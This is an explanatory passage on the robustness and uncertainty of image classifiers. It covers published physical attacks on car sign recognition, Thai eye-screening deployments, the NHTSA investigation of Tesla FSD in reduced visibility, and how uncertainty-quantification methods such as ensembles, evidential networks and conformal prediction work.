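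The researchers added the patterns with software rather than on a physical lens. The images are only 32 pixels wide, so a one-pixel snowflake covers as much of the width as a seven-pixel snowflake would on a 224-pixel image. The pattern is the same for every image and requires no information about the network, which makes the attack easy to carry out. It also makes the result as relevant to ordinary dirt on a lens as to deliberate attacks. A network that fails on two-thirds of images with fake raindrops could well fail in real rain.

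### How often attacks happen

Robust accuracy is calculated as if every image were attacked. Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur, which these tests do not measure.

Bunzel's averages for ImageNet allow a rough calculation. The robust networks score 73.1% on clean images and 46.7% under attack, and normal networks of the same designs score about 81.6% on clean images. Suppose the normal networks get nothing right under attack, and a share q of all images carries an attack as strong as the one in the test. The robust networks then make fewer errors overall if

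46.7 × q > 8.5 × (1 − q)

which holds when q is above about 15%. Few systems are likely to face attacks that often. But if an error caused by an attacker does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold drops to just under 2%.

The share also depends on what an attacker can access. People who upload pictures to a site with an automatic content filter control every pixel and may be able to try again after each rejection. To edit the image from a car's camera, an attacker would first have to break into the car's computer, and might then have simpler ways to cause a crash. Tests on commercial products give a better idea of which attacks are practical.

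## Evidence from products and systems in use

In a product, the classifier is one part of a larger system. A car's sign-recognition software has to find the sign in the camera image, identify it and decide when to show it to the driver. In a clinic, a nurse takes the photograph and acts on the result. The other steps can correct the classifier's errors or add new ones, so a product can perform better or worse than its classifier in the laboratory.

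### Attacks on commercial sign recognition

Researchers had tried most physical attacks on road signs only on their own networks. In an early exception, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial car in real driving, although a result from one car does not show how common the weakness is.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024 for *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry, but agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal which four they tested. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed-limit signs, and one both.

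The researchers recreated three published hiding attacks (RP₂, SIB and FTE), in which stickers on a sign are meant to stop the system from detecting it. Because the cars' software is secret, they designed the stickers against two public sign detectors and checked whether they also worked on the cars. They tested all 30 combinations of the three attacks, two detectors and five pairings of car and sign, running each three times.

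The cars recognised the unaltered signs in every run. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed all three times, and in the other two it succeeded all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for transfer between academic models. FTE had the highest published transfer rate, 89.8%, but failed against every car.

The two successful attacks were both on the stop-sign function of the same car, which still recognised the speed-limit sign under every attack. One of them, RP₂, had transferred only 18.9% of the time in its original paper. A product can therefore be more vulnerable to a particular attack than academic models are, even if most products resist most attacks.

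Three runs are too few to show whether an attack works for any one combination, because an attack with a true success rate of 60% would fail all three about 6% of the time. The 28 failures together are much stronger evidence. Errors in recreating the attacks are unlikely to explain them, since the recreated versions succeeded 60% to 99% of the time against the models used in the original papers.

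The tests took place on a car park roof on sunny afternoons, at 5 miles per hour. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate is generous, because it counts every car sold by the five candidate brands, including the one they did not test. The cars display either a sign or nothing, without a confidence score, so the tests cannot show whether attacks lowered the software's confidence.

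### How remembering a sign changes the outcome

Wang and colleagues suspected that the cars resisted the attacks partly because the cars keep detected signs in memory. To test this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one or three seconds, hid it for up to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past the sign's position. Three of the four cars still responded to the sign in every run. These cars kept the detection until they had passed the sign's position, whereas ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most.

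With such a memory, a hiding attack has to work during the whole approach, because one detection is enough for the car to remember the sign. An attack that makes a false sign appear has to work only once. Wang and colleagues divide the approach into m stretches, each just long enough for the car to memorise a sign. If the attack's success rates in these stretches are f₁ to fₘ, then

chance of hiding a sign = f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ

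chance of showing a false sign = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ)

If an attack has an independent 50% chance of success in each of five stretches, it has about a 3% chance of hiding a sign in all five and about a 97% chance of showing a false one in at least one. A test that averages over video frames would give 50% for both.

They applied the first formula to outdoor measurements in which the attacker knew the detector:

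| Hiding attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success with memory |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP₂ hid the sign in almost every frame at distances of 20 to 30 metres but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres, so a car with memory would almost certainly detect the sign as it approached. By contrast, a version of SIB that creates a false stop sign has an estimated success rate with memory of 87.6% against a known detector and 64.2% against other public detectors. Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars.

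The formulas treat the stretches as independent, but a pattern that fools a detector at 20 metres is probably more likely than average to fool it at 15 metres too. Hiding attacks would then succeed more often than estimated, and false signs less often.

Memory also cannot fully explain the cars' resistance. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the only car that any attack fooled had memory. The attackers' ignorance of the cars' networks and differences in training data and design that nobody outside the companies can inspect probably also mattered.

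The same arithmetic applies to errors that no attacker causes. If fog gave a detector a 50% chance of missing a stop sign in each of five independent stretches of the approach, remembering earlier detections would reduce the chance of missing the sign in all five to about 3%. The real benefit would be smaller because errors in fog tend to persist from one moment to the next. Remembering detections would also turn a 1% chance of a false detection in each stretch into a chance of about 5% over the whole approach.

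### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and untreated damage can cause blindness. Only 200 of Thailand's roughly 1,500 ophthalmologists specialise in the retina. A classifier that detects the damage in photographs could therefore screen patients whom specialists cannot reach.

The early results were good. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested a deep learning system on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. The system missed far fewer cases than the human graders but raised slightly more false alarms.

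All 25,326 photographs were gradable, meaning clear enough to judge. Clinics also take photographs that are too dark or blurred to judge, and the patients still need an answer. Suppose one photograph in five is ungradable, and a system declines to answer on those but is right on 95% of the rest. It gives a correct answer for only 76% of patients, but its accuracy on a test that leaves out ungradable photographs is still 95%.

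*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines how nurses used a deep learning system in eleven Thai clinics. According to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, the clinics were in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, and Thailand's Ministry of Public Health was a partner in the work. The researchers observed and interviewed the nurses, and found that conditions in the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' workflow.

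Room lighting can spoil these photographs. Pupils narrow in a bright room, so less light from the retina reaches the camera and the photograph is noisier. A dark room or eye drops that widen the pupils can prevent this, but a busy clinic may not have a spare room or time for the drops to work.

When a system declines a photograph, the nurse has to take another while other patients wait, or refer the patient to a specialist. A referral may mean a day's travel for someone whose eyes turn out to be healthy. Tests of selective prediction usually assign each declined image a small fixed penalty or none, but here the burden of a referral depends on how far away the specialist is.

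Before the system arrived, nurses assessed the photographs and then sent them to an ophthalmologist. Beede and colleagues found that the nurses' ability to do this assessment varied, although most felt comfortable judging whether the disease was present. A system that declines difficult photographs returns them to the same nurses and specialists, so the quality of their assessments matters too. Observation and interviews are a good way to discover such problems, but they do not measure how much each one reduces accuracy.

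*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* later followed patients at several sites in the national programme to measure the system's accuracy in routine screening. Retina specialists read the same photographs for comparison. When the system reported disease, it was right 79.2% of the time, against 75.6% for the specialists. When it reported no disease, it was right 95.5% of the time, against 92.4%. The study concludes that the system performs about as well as retina specialists, but that screening programmes have to take clinic conditions and workflow into account. Google developed the system and was one of the study's two funders.

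These percentages would change in a population where the disease is more or less common. The specialists detected 84.8% of cases and correctly cleared 95.5% of healthy patients. At those rates, a positive result is correct about 77% of the time if 15% of patients have the disease, but only about 50% of the time if 5% do. A classifier with well-calibrated confidence in one province could therefore be overconfident in another where fewer people are ill, even if nothing about the photographs changes.

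### Tesla's driver-assistance software in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone, while the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software meant to warn the driver when the cameras cannot see well enough. The warning is a form of selective prediction, but the driver has only seconds to respond, less time than someone taking over a case in a clinic.

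The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after four reported crashes. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) describes the suspected problem as the system's failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, such as glare or dust. The document that closed this first stage, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), instead describes it as a failure to detect the reduced visibility and warn the driver.

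By then the investigation covered nine crashes, in which one person died and another was injured. In the crashes it reviewed, NHTSA found that the system had not detected common conditions that impaired the cameras, or had not warned the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records included further crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

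On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and will also examine six more recent incidents. On 2 July, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. NHTSA still calls the defect "alleged", and the investigation was still under way when Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described it after another Tesla crash on 13 October.

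The investigation covers a whole driving system, so a crash cannot be attributed to a classifier without further evidence. Glare may have saturated the camera's sensor, or the network may have missed a car in a usable image. The software may also have detected the car and then lost track of it, or planned the wrong response. The driver may not have been watching. In the 13 October crash, the driver reportedly said he was asleep with FSD engaged, but investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody had shown that poor visibility played a part.

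The questions that NHTSA put to Tesla cover much of the missing evidence:

| What is missing | What NHTSA requested |
|---|---|
| Denominator | Monthly mileage since July 2024, by driving mode and vehicle model |
| Images | Video of each crash, with and without the software's annotations |
| Stated confidence | The confidence threshold that triggers each warning |
| Error rates | Correct detections, missed cases and false alarms for two versions of the visibility software |
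| Training data | The number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust |
| Cause | Vehicle logs, the planned path and the time between the last warning and the crash |

Even full answers would not give a crash rate for fog and glare, because the requested mileage is not broken down by visibility. The count of nine crashes is also probably too low, since Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes consistently. In June, Senator Markey's office (2026) complained more broadly of gaps in the safety data that NHTSA collects, and accused Tesla of promoting FSD with incomplete statistics.

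A list of crashes, like the photographs in ImageNet-A, contains only failures. It shows that late warnings happen but leaves out every drive on which the warning came in time or the car handled the fog safely.

More frequent warnings would catch more dangerous moments, but most of the warnings would be false alarms. Suppose visibility is dangerously poor in one of every 1,000 minutes of driving, and the software detects 95% of those minutes but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It then gives about ten false warnings for every justified one. At that rate, drivers may stop paying attention to the warnings. NHTSA has asked why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed the chime, and what it did to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility.

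Tesla estimates that an update to the visibility software might have affected three of the nine crashes. In April 2025, it said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. This can be true only where glare has not already saturated the sensor's pixels. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

### Where products and laboratory tests differ

The cars resisted attacks better than the laboratory results suggest, largely because Wang and colleagues could neither inspect the software nor edit the camera's image. Their results do not show that the networks in the cars are more robust than those tested in the laboratory, and an attacker who obtained the software might do much better.

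Poor visibility may be a harder problem for products than for classifiers in a benchmark. Thick fog on a road may be rare in the training data, and a single missed vehicle can kill someone, while a missed object in ImageNet-C only lowers the score slightly. The Tesla investigation also concerns whether the software raised a warning early enough, which a classifier's accuracy in fog and its average calibration don't measure.

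In the Thai studies, the system performed about as well as specialists in routine screening, but the quality of its photographs depended on rooms, equipment and staff. A test that uses only gradable images leaves out these conditions. Clinics can improve some of them without changing the classifier, as photographers did when they chose better exposures in the ImageNet-ES experiments. Drivers cannot control fog or low sun, so a car depends more on an uncertainty estimate that responds in time.

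## How the quantification methods work and what each was built to measure

To warn a driver or refer a patient when a classification is doubtful, a system needs a measure of uncertainty for each image. The UQ methods that need the least computation get this measure by running an ordinary network once per image. Others need additional networks, a different kind of training, or labelled images held out from training.

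### One prediction from one network

The maximum softmax probability is the classifier's confidence, and one minus that probability is the simplest uncertainty score. For the stop sign with logits of 4, 2 and 1, the confidence is about 84% and the score about 16%. A common alternative is the entropy of all the class probabilities, which also reflects how the remaining 16% divides among the other classes. In this example it is 0.76 bits. Both scores require almost no computation beyond the prediction itself.

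Softmax scores suit images that fall between known classes, because conflicting training labels push the class probabilities closer together. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) therefore lists softmax among the methods for data uncertainty, its term for aleatoric uncertainty. Softmax does not directly measure how closely an image resembles the training images, although confidence often drops on unfamiliar ones.

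Temperature scaling adjusts the confidence by dividing every logit by the same number T:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/T) / (exp(z₁/T) + … + exp(zₖ/T))

A T above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities change from 84%, 11% and 4% to 63%, 23% and 14%. The logits keep their order, so the classifier still chooses "stop".

Engineers choose T by running the trained network on labelled images it did not train on and picking the value that gives the lowest loss. In the theoretical setting of *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022), temperature scaling, which adjusts only this value, gave two differently trained classifiers very similar calibration, with an error of about 0.1% at a confidence of 75%.

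Vector scaling is more flexible because it uses a separate factor for each class, and matrix scaling goes further by letting each corrected logit depend on all the original ones. *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) warns that matrix scaling can overfit because it has to learn too many numbers from a small set of images, about a million numbers for 1,000 classes. Histogram binning groups held-out images by confidence and replaces the confidence in each group with the accuracy measured there. If the classifier is right on 70% of the held-out images to which it gives 80% to 90% confidence, any later image in that range is given 70%. Guo and colleagues compared several such methods and found that temperature scaling was often the most effective.

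They also assumed that the held-out images and later test images come from the same distribution. A temperature fitted to clear photographs applies the same correction in fog, where the classifier may be much more overconfident. Temperature scaling also adds no new information about an image. With two classes it cannot change which images have the highest uncertainty, and with more classes it can only reorder them using the same logits.

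### Several predictions from several models

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, often five or ten, trained from different random starting points. The entropy decomposition then separates the two kinds of uncertainty in the averaged prediction. The networks tend to agree where the training images determine the answer, but they may disagree on an unfamiliar image because training has not led them to a common answer.

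In a bootstrap ensemble, each network trains on a different random sample of the training images. Instead, He and colleagues prefer to vary the starting points and the order of images, since every network can then use all the data. Combining networks with different designs also addresses uncertainty about which design is best, which five copies of one design cannot reveal. Mucsányi and colleagues describe the shallow ensemble, which needs less computation because it shares most of the network and repeats only the output layer. Its outputs all rely on the same features, so a misleading feature is likely to affect them all.

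Monte Carlo (MC) dropout produces several predictions from one network. Dropout switches off a random share of the units in a layer during training, so the network relies less on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off for predictions, but with MC dropout they leave it on, run the same image through the network perhaps 20 times, and measure how much the predictions vary.

Dropout makes a logit vary more when it depends on a few features than when it depends on many. Suppose 100 units contribute equally to a logit of 4, and dropout removes each unit with a probability of 10% and scales up the others to keep the average at 4. The standard deviation of the logit is then about 0.13. If only four units supply the same total, the standard deviation is 0.67. The spread also depends on the dropout rate, which engineers choose. More training data reduces the spread only if it changes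 how the network combines its features.

MC dropout is usually justified as an approximation of the full Bayesian average over parameter settings, but He and colleagues list weak theoretical grounding as its drawback in their comparison of methods. Khoshsirat points out that variance across the runs may be high because the image is familiar but near the boundary between two classes, or because it is unlike anything in the training data.

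The Laplace approximation calculates a spread from the shape of the training loss. If a small change in a parameter raises the loss sharply, the training data determine that parameter well. If the loss hardly changes, many values fit the data about equally well. For one parameter, the method draws new values from a bell curve centred on the trained value, with

variance = 1 / h

where h is the curvature, or second derivative, of the total loss. A curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The total loss adds up over the training images, so more images usually increase h and narrow the curve. The estimate therefore tends to shrink with more data, as epistemic uncertainty should.

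For a whole network, the curvature is a matrix with one row and one column per parameter. A network with a million parameters would need a trillion entries, so engineers simplify by ignoring the links between parameters, splitting each layer's matrix into two smaller ones, or applying the method only to the last layer, as Mucsányi and colleagues do. Engineers also have to tune the overall width of the distribution on held-out images, and He and colleagues warn that this width may not suit new data.

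SWAG, short for stochastic weight averaging-Gaussian, estimates the spread of a network's plausible parameter values from how they change during training. Engineers save copies of the parameters at intervals, fit a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution to the saved values, and draw new sets of parameters from it. The more a parameter varies between copies, the wider its distribution. Larger training steps also scatter the copies more widely, so the estimate depends partly on the training settings.

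| Method | Source of the variation | Networks to train | Computation per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of 5 | Random starting points | 5 | 5 full runs |
| MC dropout, 20 samples | Units switched off at random | 1 | 20 full runs |
| Last-layer Laplace, 20 samples | Curvature of the loss | 1, plus the curvature calculation | 1 full run, then 20 runs of the last layer |
| SWAG, 20 samples | Parameters saved during training | 1, with saved copies | 20 full runs |

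An ensemble takes the most computation to train, but its networks can arrive at quite different solutions. The Laplace approximation and SWAG cover only the region around one solution. If the training data support a second, very different one, such as recognising a stop sign by its shape instead of its colour, these methods will usually miss it.

Two older Bayesian methods need more computation. Variational inference learns a centre and a spread for each parameter during training, which can affect the network's accuracy. Markov chain Monte Carlo moves through possible parameter settings in many small random steps. It approaches the exact Bayesian answer if it runs long enough, but He and colleagues note that nobody knows in advance how many steps it needs.

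### Spread that the network learns to output

Heteroscedastic classifiers are designed for ambiguous labels. "Heteroscedastic" means that the amount of noise differs from image to image. For each image, the network outputs average logits and a measure of how much they vary. The classifier then draws many sets of logits from the distribution these define, applies softmax to each set, and averages the resulting probabilities.

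Suppose there are only two classes, and the logit for "stop" exceeds the logit for "yield" by 2 on average. If this difference doesn't vary, the probability of "stop" is 88%. If it has a standard deviation of 3, the average probability falls to about 72%. When similar training images have conflicting labels, a wider spread lowers the training loss because it makes the predicted probabilities less extreme. The network can therefore learn which kinds of images are ambiguous.

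A heteroscedastic classifier learns the spread of its logits only from conflicting labels, so it misses systematic label errors, and training does not determine the spread on an unfamiliar image. It needs a larger output layer and repeated sampling of the logits, but the main network runs only once. HET-XL, a later version for problems with many classes, puts the noise in the features just before the logits. Mucsányi and colleagues describe a combined method that uses a learned spread for aleatoric uncertainty and MC dropout for epistemic uncertainty.

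A more direct approach is to train an extra output to predict the network's loss, or the chance that its answer is right. This output is meant to detect errors from any cause, but training it requires examples of errors, and a large network makes few on its training images.

### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a positive number for each class, α₁ to α_K, instead of class probabilities. These numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a likelihood to every possible list of class probabilities. The average probability of class k is αₖ/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the numbers. A larger α₀ gives a narrower distribution. Designers interpret α₀ as the amount of evidence behind the prediction, so a low α₀ means high epistemic uncertainty.

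| Outputs for stop, yield, speed limit | Average prediction | α₀ | Standard deviation of the "stop" probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3 | 24 points |
| 40, 40, 40 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 120 | 4 points |
| 8, 1, 1 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 10 | 12 points |
| 80, 10, 10 | 80%, 10%, 10% | 100 | 4 points |

The outputs 1, 1, 1 represent ignorance, since every list of probabilities is equally likely, while 40, 40, 40 represent an image known to be ambiguous. An evidential network can express this difference in a single run, whereas an ensemble needs several. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, found that many evidential methods use α₀ as their epistemic score and others use mutual information.

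The main objection is to how the network learns α₀. A typical training loss adds the ordinary loss, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, to a penalty, with weight λ, for moving away from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1). Without the penalty, a distribution with no spread gives the lowest loss, because the average loss over several predictions cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. The epistemic uncertainty would then be zero however little data the network had.

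The penalty preserves some spread, but λ determines how much. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several widely used training losses all push the outputs towards

αₖ = 1 + P(class k | image) / λ

Suppose the correct probabilities for an image are 80%, 10% and 10%, so the correct aleatoric uncertainty is 0.92 bits. With λ = 0.01, the target outputs are 81, 11 and 11, and the entropy decomposition gives 0.95 bits of aleatoric and 0.01 bits of epistemic uncertainty. With λ = 0.1, the targets are 9, 2 and 2, and the decomposition gives 1.10 bits of aleatoric and 0.10 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The formula does not include the number of training images, so the epistemic part stays the same however many images the network trains on.

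The proof applies to a perfectly trained, fully flexible network, but Shen and colleagues observed the same behaviour in practice. As they added training data, test accuracy rose while the epistemic score stayed almost constant. They also report errors in the proofs of a 2022 critique, although their own theorem supports its conclusion that the score does not vanish with more data. Jürgens and colleagues compare the Dirichlet distribution with a reference distribution that an epistemic estimate should match, and conclude that evidential methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully.

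Uncertainty scores with the wrong scale can still be used to spot unfamiliar images, as long as those images score higher than familiar ones. Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks can work as detectors in this way. Training pushes α₀ up to about 1/λ on familiar images, so a much lower value can reveal an unfamiliar one. But the basic loss does not control α₀ on images unlike those in training.

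Designers have tried two solutions to this problem. Prior networks also train on unfamiliar images, with 1, 1, 1 as the target. Posterior networks estimate how many training images of each class have features similar to the input's, and use these estimates as the evidence. In Shen and colleagues' tests, how well training on unfamiliar images worked depended on the network's design, and posterior networks' density estimates could fail even with a moderate number of features. Evidential methods typically require unfamiliar training images, according to He and colleagues, but only two of the six methods in Shen and colleagues' theoretical comparison use them.

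Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022) reached a similar verdict in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, calling evidential regression, which predicts quantities instead of classes, a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, still uses evidential learning as a heuristic. It adds a reward for spread and stops training early so that the distribution does not collapse to a point.

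Shen and colleagues propose training several ordinary networks on random subsets of the data, then training one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The evidential network's epistemic score then reflects real disagreement between models. Prediction still takes one run, but training takes as much computation as training an ensemble, which removes part of the original appeal of evidential networks.

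### Distance from the training images

Distance methods might directly detect an image unlike anything in the training set by measuring how far it is from the training images. They compare features from one of the network's later layers rather than pixels, because moving a stop sign sideways changes thousands of pixels.

The Mahalanobis method first runs all the training images through the network and calculates the mean features μₖ of each class. It also calculates Σ, the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within classes and how they vary together. For a new image with features f, the score is the distance to the nearest class:

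D = smallest value over k of (f − μₖ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

If the features vary independently, the distance score is the sum of their squared deviations, with each deviation first divided by that feature's standard deviation. A deviation of 3 adds 9 to the score if the standard deviation is 1, but only 1 if it is 3. The network needs no retraining, and the distance takes little computation. The version that Mucsányi and colleagues tested also alters each image slightly to separate familiar images from unfamiliar ones more clearly, and it needs held-out images for tuning.

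Distance to the nearest class mean is a poor measure of ambiguity among familiar images. Take two equally common classes and a single feature, with means of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 1 within each class. An image at 1 is halfway between the means, so each class has a probability of 50%. An image at −1 belongs to the first class with a probability of about 98%. Both images get the same score because both are 1 away from the nearest mean. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found no correlation between Mahalanobis scores and disagreement among human annotators. They regard this as a strength, because the score could be used as an epistemic estimate alongside a separate aleatoric one.

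A distance score fails if the network gives an unfamiliar image the same features as a familiar one, which researchers call feature collapse. To prevent it, the network must roughly preserve distances between images. For any two images x and x′ with features h(x) and h(x′), designers want

L₁ × distance(x, x′) < distance(h(x), h(x′)) < L₂ × distance(x, x′)

for some constants L₁ and L₂. The lower limit keeps different images apart, and the upper limit stops small changes from having large effects.

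Spectral normalisation enforces such limits by capping how much each layer can stretch its input. Many networks consist of blocks that add a correction to their input. If the correction multiplies distances by at most 0.5, the block keeps every distance between 0.5 and 1.5 times its original size. Over ten such blocks, the guaranteed minimum falls to 0.5¹⁰, or about a thousandth of the original distance. Real networks may preserve distances much better than this worst case. Preserving pixel distances between images also does not ensure that similar objects end up close together, which He and colleagues list as the main weakness of distance-aware networks.

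SNGP (spectral-normalized Gaussian process) combines this constraint with a different final layer. A Gaussian process is a model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its training examples. With one exactly known example and a standard similarity function, the variance at distance d is

variance = 1 − exp(−d²)

The variance is 0 at the example, 0.22 at a distance of 0.5, 0.63 at 1 and 0.98 at 2. SNGP uses this variance to lower confidence on images far from the training data. An exact Gaussian process for n training images requires about n³ operations, or roughly 2 × 10¹⁸ for ImageNet's 1.28 million, so SNGP uses an approximation. Engineers have to train the network with the constraint, but prediction takes only one run of the network.

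DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) also uses spectral normalisation, but keeps the softmax output. After training, it fits a bell-shaped distribution to the features of each class and uses these to calculate how dense the training data is around a new image. It treats low density as epistemic uncertainty and the entropy of the softmax output as aleatoric uncertainty. In the example with means of 0 and 2, softmax entropy would be higher for the ambiguous image at 1 than for the clear one at −1.

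### Altered copies of the same image

Gawlikowski and colleagues list test-time augmentation among the main approaches to uncertainty, alongside ensembles and Bayesian methods. It runs the same network on several altered copies of an image, for example with different cropping or brightness. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and the disagreement among them is the uncertainty score. If four copies give "stop" probabilities of 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, the average is 60%, and the variation shows that the answer depends on details of framing or light.

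The method needs no extra training, but the computation it requires grows with the number of copies. The alterations must leave the correct label unchanged. Mirroring preserves the label of a dog photograph but changes a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

Disagreement between the copies can reflect either kind of uncertainty. A crop may remove the part of the sign that identifies it, which makes that copy ambiguous, or the network may never have learned to handle a slightly darker sign. The score can also be too low, because a network trained on the same alterations has learned to give consistent answers, which may be wrong. Digital copies also do not reproduce many real changes, which may be why they did worst in Tsuei and colleagues' tests on video.

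### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels instead of a score. It guarantees that the set contains the correct label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, even if the classifier's confidence is badly calibrated. The procedure with 1,000 labelled calibration images, which the network must not have trained on, has four steps:

1. Run the classifier on each calibration image and calculate a score of one minus the probability it gives to the correct label. A high score means the classifier did badly.
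2. Sort the 1,000 scores from smallest to largest.
3. Multiply 1,001 by 0.9, which gives 900.9, and round up. The 901st smallest score is the threshold q.
4. For a new image, include every label whose own score, one minus its probability, is at most q.

If q is 0.85, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 15%. A clear sign with probabilities of 84%, 11% and 4% gets the set {stop}. A foggy one with 48%, 41% and 11% gets {stop, yield}. A larger set means more uncertainty, whatever its cause. The method adds almost no computation once q is known, and it needs no retraining.

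If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its correct label is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places when ranked with the calibration scores. It therefore has a 901/1,001 chance, or just over 90%, of being no higher than the 901st smallest calibration score. The guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but the sets are larger and less useful.

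The 90% is an average over all images. If 90% of the signs are clear and 10% are foggy, the prediction sets could contain the correct label for 94% of the clear signs but only 54% of the foggy ones. The overall rate is still 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%, or 90%. The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration images, the coverage from any one set typically differs from 90% by about one percentage point.

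The argument requires the calibration and test images to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent random photographs from the same stretch of road and the same mix of weather are exchangeable. If all the calibration photographs show clear weather and fog then sets in, a new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the old ones. With q still at 0.85, the prediction set includes only labels given a probability of at least 15%. If the correct label reaches 15% in only 70% of foggy photographs, coverage in fog is 70%.

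Weighted conformal prediction can correct for a change in the mix of images. Each calibration image gets a weight equal to

w = how common such images are in use / how common they are in the calibration set

Suppose 900 calibration images are clear and 100 are foggy, but half the images in use will be foggy. Each clear image has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each foggy one a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5, so foggy images make up half the calibration weight instead of a tenth. The threshold is the smallest score at which the accumulated weight reaches 90% of the total, including the weight of the new image. The correction assumes covariate shift and requires reliable weights, which engineers usually have to estimate, and it cannot help if the calibration set contains no foggy images.

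Adaptive conformal prediction instead adjusts to errors as they occur. For a target error rate of 10%, a simple rule changes the permitted error rate α after each prediction:

new α = old α + γ × (0.1 − error)

Here the error is 1 if the set missed the correct label and 0 otherwise, and γ is the size of the adjustment. With γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α by 0.009, which leads to larger sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. These changes balance at one miss for every nine successes. The rule controls the long-run error rate even if the weather changes, but the sets can miss many labels just after fog arrives. The rule also needs the correct label soon after each prediction. That is feasible when forecasting tomorrow's electricity demand, but a car rarely receives the correct label for a sign it has passed.

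### Sorting the methods by source

The survey by He and colleagues, in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys*, sorts methods by the source of uncertainty they address. Its "sources" correspond to the aleatoric and epistemic kinds:

| Category in the survey | What causes the uncertainty | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Data uncertainty | Measurement noise, overlapping classes | Softmax, temperature scaling, learned output distributions, generative models |
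| Model uncertainty | Unsuitable design, poorly determined parameters, test images unlike the training images | MC dropout, Laplace approximation and other Bayesian methods; ensembles; SNGP and other distance-aware networks |
| Both | Any of the above | Ensembles or dropout combined with a learned output distribution; evidential networks; conformal prediction |

The categories describe what each method is meant to measure, though some can measure more. He et al. note that Bayesian networks and ensembles can also capture data uncertainty if one averages the individual models' class probabilities. Conformal prediction covers both data and model uncertainty but does not separate them, since it can return the same two labels for an ambiguous image as for an unfamiliar one.

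Khoshsirat assigns a separate tool to each of three kinds of uncertainty. Ten networks measure model uncertainty. An autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it, measures distributional uncertainty, on the reasoning that it will rebuild unfamiliar images badly. For data uncertainty, Khoshsirat replaces softmax with outputs that need not sum to one, and divides the sum of all outputs below the top two by the gap between the top two. This formula can miss data uncertainty when the top two outputs are nearly tied. It scores outputs of 0.80, 0.78 and 0.001 as less uncertain (0.05) than the much clearer 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 (0.125).

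The division by He and colleagues has no separate category for environmental change. They count a shift between training and test images as model uncertainty and sensor noise as data uncertainty. A photograph taken at dusk can involve both, because the camera collects less light and the training set may contain few dark scenes. An engineer who expects fog or darkness therefore cannot choose a method from the table alone.

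Attacks have no separate category either, and none of the calculations above has a term for whether someone designed the image to cause an error. An adversarial perturbation is not random measurement noise. It does make the image differ from the training images, but an attacker can choose the perturbation so that a particular uncertainty score stays low.

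## Comparative tests: which methods respond to which source

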